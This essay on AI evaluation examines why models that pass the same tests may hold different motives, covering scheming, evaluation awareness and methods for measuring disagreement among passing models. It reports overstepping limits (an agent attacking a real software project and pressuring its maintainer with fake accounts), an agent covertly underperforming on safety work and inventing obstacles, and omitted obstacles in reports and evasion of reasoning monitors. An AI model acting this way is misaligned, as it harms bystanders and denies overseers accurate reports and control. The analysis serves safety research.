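Models that behave the same way on every test may do so for different reasons. Suppose two coding assistants both tell the user when a program they wrote doesn't work. Training gave one a tendency to report accurately and the other a tendency to avoid whatever graders penalise, which so far has included false reports. A developer who filters on test results cannot tell them apart, but they may start to behave differently when a task is too long or obscure for anyone to check.

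### The behavioral selection model

An essay published in December 2025 set out the behavioral selection model, a way to reason about such cases. It treats an AI's decisions as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that make some actions more likely. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions in training, so those patterns are more likely to influence what the AI does after release.

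A *motivation*, in this sense, is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to bring about some outcome. It doesn't have to resemble a human desire. The essay counts even a tendency to close every open bracket in a program as a motivation. An AI can have many motivations at once, and some operate only in certain situations.

The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a grading model. Some of the test cases contain mistakes. An AI that only wants to write correct code will fail those cases and lose reward, so training favours other motives over the one the developer intended. An AI that wants reward will pass the faulty cases. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future will also pass them, if it works out that high reward leads to release and release leads to the power to make paperclips. The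 reward-seeking AI and the paperclip-seeking AI write the same code and earn the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't select between them.

The essay compares this process, loosely, to Bayesian updating. In symbols,

P(m | selected) = P(m) · f(m) / Σ P(m′) · f(m′),

where P(m) is how readily training would produce motive m if behaviour were never rewarded or penalised, f(m) is how strongly selection favours the behaviour that m leads to, and the sum covers all possible motives. If two motives lead to the same behaviour, f is the same for both and their relative odds stay where they started.

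### Three families of motive

Some motives are directed at selection itself. A reward-seeking AI does what it expects to earn high reward, and an influence-seeking AI does what it expects will keep its own patterns in control of the released model. After release, both would probably keep responding to whatever pressures they meet, especially if the developer continues to train the model on its real work. The essay describes these motives as more controllable than most, though they can still produce strange behaviour.

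Other AIs, which the essay calls schemers, would seek selection as a means to something else, as in the paperclip example. Their final goals could be almost anything, but lasting power helps with most long-term goals, so according to the essay, schemers would probably seek power after release. They might also take risks that an influence-seeker would avoid, such as doing poor work on safety research, if that served their goals better than staying in use.

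The remaining family is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high reward. One might apply only to programming and another only to conversation. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model exploited flaws in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A model with such a patchwork might act after release much as it did in training, or it might have a dangerous motive that nothing in training had triggered. A patchwork lacks a suitable motive for each new kind of task, so a more general motive can earn more reward during training.

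All of these AIs could behave identically on ordinary training tasks. A developer can try to tell them apart by credibly offering them high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which the essay calls an honest test.

| Motive | Likely response to the offer | Likely behaviour after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Accepts | Follows whatever earns reward locally |
| Influence over the released model | Declines, to avoid removal | Acts well enough to stay in use |
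| A distant goal that needs power | Declines, to get released | Seeks power when an opportunity arises |
| A patchwork | Depends on which motives the offer engages | Depends on which motives the situation engages |

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models that have passed every ordinary evaluation. Of these, 100 have the intended motives, 50 are schemers, 200 seek reward and 650 are patchworks. A further test that rejects all the reward-seekers and half the patchworks leaves 475. The share with the intended motives rises from 10% to 21%, and the share of schemers rises from 5% to 10.5%. The test removed 525 flawed candidates but no schemers, so the ratio of well-motivated models to schemers is still two to one.

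That ratio improves if schemers make mistakes, such as misjudging which situations are tests or planning badly. If each schemer had an independent 5% chance of exposing itself in each of thirty further tests, only 21% would pass all thirty, leaving about nine well-motivated models for every schemer. According to the essay, schemers are likely to fail inspection less often than reward-seekers, because they want to be released, but they may still fail sometimes.

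Retraining models after they fail an evaluation can undo this benefit. According to the essay, if developers keep training against examples close to their evaluations, they may give the model a narrow motive to behave well in evaluations, or make it better at recognising when it is being evaluated. The essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

### Why counting motives is not enough

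The December essay gives a counting argument for expecting schemers. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek release, so there are many more possible schemers than possible reward-seekers. A reader objected that such counts prove nothing without an account of which motives neural-network training tends to produce.

The objection is sound, because P(m) can differ enormously between motives. Suppose there are 10,000 possible long-term goals and training would produce each with a probability of one in a million. Schemers would then have a combined probability of 1%, and a single kind of patchwork with a probability of 20% would be twenty times as likely.

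The essay discusses what training might favour, but its considerations conflict. One general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers. Speed would favour habits, because a model that repeats what worked before can skip reasoning about why reward serves a distant goal. A schemer that only pursues reward throughout training might also lose its original goal through disuse.

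Some evidence from current models suggests that selection is far from complete. According to the essay, many models probably never learn certain forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they don't try them during training. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Developers also train models on written descriptions of the character they want, which could make the intended motives more likely from the start. One reader argued that this training was the most promising method available and that the essay's framework did not describe it well.

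A June 2026 clarification explained why motives matter even when they produce the same training behaviour. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may do so from a general desire for reward or from a habit specific to that type of task. If the model became capable enough, a general desire for reward might lead it to plan competently in an unfamiliar setting, which the habit is unlikely to do.

The clarification also compared AI motives with human ones. People vary in how much they seek status, take risks or want children. Selection favoured each of these motives in at least part of the ancestral population, but they lead to very different lives today.

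It concedes that the original model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what advanced AIs want. It also expects AIs to influence one another through shared memory and communication, much as people do through culture, so their motives may change after release. Two models that had the same motives when they passed their tests could then come to differ, even if the tests had measured both perfectly.

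### When test results cannot identify a model

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this general concern as a theorem. It starts with the set H of all possible interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and the model's responses. An evaluation E covers a finite part of that set, H_E. This is true of any benchmark or team of human testers, however many questions they ask.

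A model's behaviour may also depend on signs that it is being tested. Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that a model of kind θ takes action a after history h when it can also observe z. Here z is any information correlated with being tested, which could be an explicit notice or just a slight difference in formatting.

The theorem also requires the space of possible models to contain two kinds, θ and θ′, that respond identically throughout the evaluation but differently on some history outside it.

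Under these premises, no analysis of the test results can tell θ from θ′. The probability of any particular test record h of t steps is

P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) · ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) · π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z),

where oᵢ is the i-th input, aᵢ is the response to it, and the product runs over all t steps. The inputs come from the evaluators' procedure, and the two kinds of model respond alike to every one of them. Replacing θ with θ′ therefore changes nothing in the formula. Every possible test record is equally likely under both, and no rule for reading the results can do better than a guess.

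The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair exists. If one does, the conclusion follows even if neither model reacts to signs of testing. Those signs matter because they make such pairs easier to imagine and extend the problem to familiar inputs. The earlier guarantee, that a model which passes 200 random tests probably fails on less than 1.5% of similar inputs, assumes that the model treats a new request the same way it treated the tests. If its behaviour depends on z, it could solve 200 word problems in an evaluation and fail on the 201st from the same bank when a customer sends it. Testing it on more problems from the bank would not reveal this if the model could still tell that they were tests.

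Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with two simulated agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe path. After release, they appear only half the time. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, while the second takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 simulated runs of each in the test setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the release setting, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

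The theorem implies that passing places a model in a class whose members all behave the same way in the tests, without identifying which member it is. Some members' behavior may depend on signs of testing because they have a hidden goal, and others' because they learned a fragile shortcut, like the BERT models that matched words instead of using grammar. Santos-Grueiro notes that test results cannot distinguish between these causes either.

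The tests are still informative because they exclude every model that fails, and a model that openly gives dangerous answers will fail a reasonable safety evaluation. The theorem also doesn't show that hidden differences are likely, since it assigns no probabilities to θ and θ′. Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that behaved differently when told it was under evaluation, which proves that such models can exist but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

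A further result limits how much behaviour can change with the setting. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what a model can observe and whether it is in a test or in real use. If the two settings are equally common, the share of responses of any given kind can differ between them by at most

V ≤ √(2I).

If a yes-or-no sign correctly identifies the setting 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is ten percentage points. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 86 points. For the limit to be one response in a thousand, the sign could be right at most 50.05% of the time. More realistic tests therefore tighten the guarantee, but even a slight clue allows a rare and serious failure that never appears in testing.

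### What recent models show about recognising tests

Evaluation awareness here means acting differently because of a test, not just recognising one. A model can remark that a scenario looks artificial and then behave as it would anywhere else. It can also respond to signs of testing that its written reasoning never mentions. Developers mostly measure recognition, because they can count remarks in the reasoning or ask the model afterwards whether it noticed a test.

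The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, considers tests for misalignment much harder to design than tests of capability. An alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, rather than what it can do. A model that detects the test may not respond as it would to a real chance.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one check for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. Finding no cases in a sample of that size would mean, with 95% confidence, that visible sandbagging occurs in at most about 0.3% of transcripts. But thezvi objects that the check relies on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic's position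 was that a model might not always reveal them, but was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it.

More recent cards still show the problem, with signs of test recognition increasing from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its evidence could not confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness, and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones.

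Anthropic also tries to establish why a model acted badly. A model that complied with a harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and continued. An agent that went beyond its instructions may have made a mistake, or knowingly pursued a conflicting aim of its own. Different causes need different safeguards, even when the actions are the same. To tell them apart, Anthropic looks at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning, though Anthropic treats that reasoning with caution.

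### The UK institute's replays

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to study this question. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of what AI agents could do in cyberattacks, run under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No harm resulted.

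During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that had been an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

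After about four added facts, on average, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all sixteen facts, it still continued the attack in every run.

An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section to the summary ordering the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary, so the result may not show how well an ordinary instruction would work.

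A developer who tested Mythos 5 only with direct questions could therefore have passed a model that acted against its own answers. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. Their explanation would fit a patchwork of motives, some of which operate only in certain settings.

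Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated also looked biased. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen types of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, and every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the model does it in order to complete the task, although they say the motive is hard to establish.

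Other models had milder versions of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays.

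Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even when it was told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

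### Equal scores with different explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Each placed a model in a cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts had failed. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

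| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

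Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero on this test, so both would pass any threshold. But Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong or not allowed, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. If an attack became easier, GPT-5.5's score might rise while Opus 5.5's stayed at zero. The reasons in the table don't confirm this, because a stated reason may not be the real one and the models often gave several. A developer could still test this prediction, and could not have made it from the scores alone.

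The low scores of Anthropic's newer models may reflect better behaviour, or a better ability to notice when their behaviour is being checked. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer models did both much more often.

Two models can get the same overall score but attack at very different rates in real use. Suppose one model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test and attacks in a third of the runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 97% of runs, it will attack in 1% of runs overall. A second model that attacks 1% of the time, regardless of signs of testing, would get the same score. If nothing in real use suggested a test, the first model could attack 33% of the time and the second 1%.

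XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. In a September assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic had found that biased reasoning declined across its released models over time, and suggested that updated training environments were responsible. It could not find a single root cause for the bias in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues don't dispute that the newer models attacked less often in their scenarios, but they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

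Some models may instead have attacked more because they treated the setting as a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still matter because they broke the rules of the exercise and because a model can mistake something real for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the July incident when it called a real person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

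These results all come from cybersecurity exercises run with the models' usual cyber safeguards off, so they do not show how often the same models would misbehave in other work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Even if tests cannot identify a model's motives, a developer can still argue that the model is safe for other reasons. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

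METR's best guess in October was that the risk had been low as of July, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the review as questioning the method of Anthropic's report while affirming that the risk was low.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report also disclosed that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, as Thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to why the model acts as it does.

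If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer can argue that it is safe in that respect without knowing its motives. An Anthropic researcher used this argument to defend the release of Claude Opus 4. The argument weakens as models become more capable. Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to its successors, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because more capable models can overcome practical barriers that stopped earlier ones.

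## Finding and measuring disagreement among passing models

A developer can measure how differently its passing models behave even if it cannot tell why they behave well. The earlier comparison of thirteen survivors with random sets of thirteen did this once, at the end of testing. Repeating the comparison after every threshold, on several kinds of input, tests whether passing more evaluations makes models behave alike.

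### A test of the narrowing claim

The test needs a varied pool of candidates. If all 300 are neighbouring checkpoints from one run, they may already agree so closely that no threshold could make a visible difference. A developer could instead do ten training runs with different seeds, data and methods, and take thirty checkpoints from each.

The developer then fixes the thirty thresholds and collects groups of new inputs that are increasingly unlike the tests. The first group could be fresh questions from the same banks. The second could be such questions translated into another language or placed inside a long document. The last could contain several unrelated kinds of task that no evaluation resembles, such as a day of unsupervised office work. The developer doesn't need an answer key for any of these inputs, but has to decide beforehand what counts as a different answer.

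Every candidate answers every new input, including the candidates that will later fail. Ron and colleagues' experiment lacked this baseline.

The developer applies the first threshold, calculates the average disagreement rate among the remaining pairs, applies the second threshold, and so on. A pool of 300 has 44,850 pairs, but there is no need to compare them one by one. If m models answer an input and nₐ of them give answer a, the share of pairs that disagree is

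1 − Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [m(m − 1)].

When ten of thirteen survivors say yes and three say no, this comes to 1 − 96/156, or 38%.

At each step, the developer also calculates the disagreement in many random subsets of the same size from the original pool. The average disagreement across these subsets matches the pool's whatever their size, but it varies more from subset to subset when they are small.

Disagreement is harder to measure in language models because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two models say yes with probabilities p and q. They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the first model differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreements from the disagreement between the models leaves (p − q)². Two models that each say yes half the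 time will disagree half the time, but the corrected figure is zero because their probabilities are the same. To estimate self-disagreement, the developer needs at least two answers from each model to each input.

### Results that would support or refute the claim

In the invented figures below, each threshold passes nine-tenths of the candidates that reach it.

| Thresholds applied | Survivors | Disagreement on familiar inputs | On distant inputs, if the claim holds | On distant inputs, if it fails |
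| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 177 | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 15 | 62 | 7% | 18% | 31% |
| 30 | 13 | 4% | 9% | 29% |

Suppose 95% of random sets of thirteen candidates disagree on between 25% and 35% of distant inputs. If the survivors disagreed on 9%, that would be good evidence that the tests narrowed behaviour. A rate of 29% would count against the claim for these tests and these inputs, because the survivors would vary as much as randomly chosen candidates, despite agreeing closely on familiar questions.

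Disagreement could still fall to 9% only because checkpoints from some training runs passed more often than those from others, as in the earlier example of runs A and B. To check this, the developer can draw random subsets with the same number of checkpoints from each run as the surviving set, and see whether the checkpoints within each subset agree as closely as the survivors do. Higher accuracy alone can also reduce disagreement on inputs with right answers, so the distant group should include requests that allow several good answers.

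With hard thresholds, the same thirteen candidates survive whatever order the thresholds are applied in, but the intermediate figures depend on that order. Averaging over many random orders shows how much a typical fifth or fifteenth threshold adds. The test can also be inconclusive if, for example, only three candidates survive, because they form only three pairs to compare and random sets of three may vary too much to rule anything out.

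### Searching for inputs that separate models

Random inputs work for estimating how often models disagree, but they are a slow way to find out what the models disagree about. If two models differ on one request in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. If a search finds a kind of request on which they differ one time in twenty, 59 requests of that kind give the same chance.

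Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed an early search of this sort, query by committee, in 1992. The committee is a group of models that all fit the examples seen so far. The algorithm searches for an input on which they disagree, obtains the correct answer, and discards the models that were wrong. An input that splits the committee evenly removes half of it, so four well-chosen inputs could reduce thirteen models to one. A surviving set is also such a committee, but an open-ended request may have no correct answer. Someone then has to read the models' answers and decide whether the difference matters.

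Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. Their program starts with a plain request and adds complications from a catalogue, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal. It favours choices that have already brought the pass rate close to 50%. The method assumes that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty β with probability

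1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Under this formula, two models whose abilities differ by 0.5 have pass rates about one percentage point apart on an easy item that both pass at least 97% of the time, and 12 points apart on an item whose difficulty is midway between their abilities. Wang and colleagues give a real example of a gap that was not visible on an easier test. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science test GPQA, but differed by more than 20% on the harder SuperGPQA.

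The formula also limits what the search can find, because it places all models on one scale of ability for each category. It therefore assumes that two equally able models are equally likely to pass any given item. This works for a developer comparing how well two models resist flattery, but it is poor at detecting differences between models that are equally good overall and fail on different items.

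A benchmark's selection rule can even remove such cases. For *Claw-Eval-Live*, a set of office and software tasks for AI agents, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose 105 tasks from 157 candidates. The rule favoured tasks on which the leading pilot models' scores followed a ranking fixed in advance. This makes the ranking clearer, but tasks on which a lower-ranked model beats a higher-ranked one are less likely to be chosen, and those tasks are good evidence that the two models have different strengths. Even so, they found that models with similar pass rates could differ in how much of the work they completed.

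### Setting stated principles against each other

Several AI companies train their models on written principles that can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used such conflicts to find differences among twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values, and for each pair, language models wrote a request that forced a choice between the two. They also generated versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one side. In one request, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs,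 with no caveats. The process produced more than 410,000 usable requests, including a varied subset of 300,000.

To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses to each request, from one that strongly opposed a value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6). An automated step then matched each model's answer to this range. The disagreement score is the standard deviation across models for each of the two values, whichever is larger. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5.

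At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests. The researchers report substantial divergence across most of the models on more than 70,000. A score of 1.5 requires two models to be at least three points apart, but a single outlier can be enough. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is 1.66. The score also uses only one answer from each model, so it includes some of the random variation that the (p − q)² correction would remove. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these proportions do not measure how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

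The comparison among OpenAI's models is more directly relevant to filtering, because the company trains its models to follow one published document, the Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table covers 1,000 scenarios of each kind and counts ambiguous answers as failures.

| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five fail |
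| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues use disagreement mainly to find contradictions and gaps in the document. But the 17.9% is also a direct example of models meeting the same standard in different ways. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer, so a compliance threshold would not have narrowed this difference.

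The judging was unreliable. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and they often disagreed because they read the same rule differently. One judge accepted a home-school science curriculum without evolution because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because the omission was misleading.

Some disagreement also came from outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had placed an extra safety classifier around Opus. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore use the same filters for all of them. The twelve models differed in size, age and maker, and the researchers did not match them on test scores. Their results show that inputs on which released models disagree are easy to find, but do not estimate how much models that pass the same thresholds can still differ.

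### Matched tasks and a newer model

Newer models can still behave differently when only the apparent purpose of a task changes. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI study that gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. One version was presented as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

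The pairs differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both versions. OpenAI first learned of the problem in August, when staff complained that Astra kept adding needless preconditions or reporting nonexistent obstacles. One researcher's project had stalled for days but moved quickly after a switch to another model.

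The gap was almost zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training continued. Checkpoints from a single run could therefore differ on these tasks, and a developer who tested only the capabilities version would not see the difference.

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about safety research. The gap shrank to 0.75 points after the company excluded every sample in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety work, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning.

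### Predicting agreement on shifted inputs

For some image classifiers, a developer can predict disagreement on new inputs without searching for it. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar inputs and on shifted ones, such as the same kinds of photograph with added fog. When they plotted one rate against the other, the pairs often fell almost exactly on a straight line. Miller and colleagues had earlier found a similar line for accuracy, and the two lines nearly coincided:

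Φ⁻¹(rate on shifted inputs) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar inputs) + b.

The rate can be either a network's accuracy or how often two networks agree, and a and b are nearly the same in both cases. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which makes the line straighter.

Measuring agreement requires no answer key, so a developer can fit the agreement line with unlabelled inputs and use it to estimate accuracy. For foggy versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. It predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs will get 88.3% of foggy ones right. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.4%. The agreement line also implies that two networks that disagree on 5% of ordinary photographs will disagree on about 11.7% of foggy ones.

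The method works only where the points lie close to a line. The table gives R², the share of variation the line explains, for five of the shifts Baek and colleagues studied.

| Shifted inputs | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foggy CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.738 | 0.424 |
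| Cancer tissue images | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Networks with the same accuracy on familiar tissue images could differ widely in accuracy on shifted ones. A developer can get early warning of this from a poorly fitting agreement line, before anyone labels the new images. But even when the agreement line fits well, its slope may not match that of the accuracy line. On one reproduction of CIFAR-10, both lines fitted almost perfectly, yet their slopes differed by more than chance would explain. The slopes also differed for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

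Checkpoints from the same training run also fell on the line, so the pattern could apply to a developer's own pool of models. Where the pattern holds, it supports the claim that passing many thresholds makes models behave alike on untested inputs, because thresholds that increase agreement on familiar inputs should also increase it on shifted ones.

But the fit may be much worse among survivors with nearly equal scores. Suppose a line explains 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data across a pool of good and bad networks. If the survivors' scores on familiar data are only a twentieth as spread out, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the line explains just 33% of the variation among them. So a nearly perfect fit across a large pool is compatible with the wide differences that D'Amour and colleagues found among fifty classifiers with almost identical scores.

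*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the method worked for large pretrained models only with careful control of how the fine-tuned copies differed. It was especially important to randomize the starting values of the final classifying layer, which were also one of the two things that varied in McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs. The language models in the study, including GPT-2, Llama and Vicuna, all fell on the same accuracy line despite their different pretraining.

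More recent evidence is mixed. In the 2026 speech experiment, scores on familiar recordings did not predict which of six versions did best on another collection. But the familiar scores were almost identical, so even a real linear relationship would have been hard to detect. Banerjee and colleagues found that agreement still helped to detect errors in classifiers, including fine-tuned language models. Using several equally accurate models instead of one to choose which predictions a person should check left substantially fewer errors unchecked and moderately increased the number of checks.

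### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's November 2026 release is a public example of models that had similar test results but differed in a specific behaviour. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly agentic ones, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Capability scores also rose, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

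An overall average could easily hide the change in reporting. If a developer averaged forty evaluations, a fall of 20 points on two of them would lower the average by one point. Those two tests might matter more than the other thirty-eight to someone who relies on the model's report to decide whether a job is finished.

Outside testers also disagreed about how much the models differed. thezvi describes OpenAI's biology tests as showing very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two models can therefore look nearly equal or clearly different depending on who chooses the inputs. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, a difference that ordinary task scores would not reveal.

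OpenAI deliberately made these successive releases different, so comparing them does not show how much candidates from a single pool would vary.

### Faults that disagreement cannot reveal

Comparing passing models cannot expose a fault that they all share, like the circle mistake in the coding agents' programs. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges considered this a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view. Whether or not they were right, a search for disagreement would have missed this case because the models all refused. Li and colleagues' selection rule has a similar limitation because it drops any task that every pilot model fails.

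The risk depends on how common the fault is. If half of a large pool has a fault that is unrelated to the tests, the chance that all thirteen survivors have it is about one in 8,000. If nine-tenths of the pool has it, the chance is 25%. Candidates with a common origin may well share faults that widely. A developer can improve the odds by adding rejected candidates, earlier releases and other companies' models to the comparison. Matched tasks compare each model with itself, so OpenAI's pairs could have revealed the gap even if every available model had it. Neither method helps much if the models identify the new inputs as tests and behave differently in real use.

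An input on which passing models behave differently becomes another threshold once a developer adds it to the evaluation suite. OpenAI is developing new evaluations for the hidden underperformance it found in GPT-6 Astra. Once every candidate has to pass them, they will no longer reveal differences among the models that pass, and the developer will have to search for new inputs that do. If engineers also train on the failures, a pass becomes weaker evidence of how a model behaves on other inputs.

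When a search finds inputs on which passing models disagree, a developer can randomly split them into two halves, using one as a new threshold and reserving the other only for measuring disagreement. If the models that pass the new threshold agree on the first half but still disagree as much as before on the second, the threshold has removed only the differences it tested directly.
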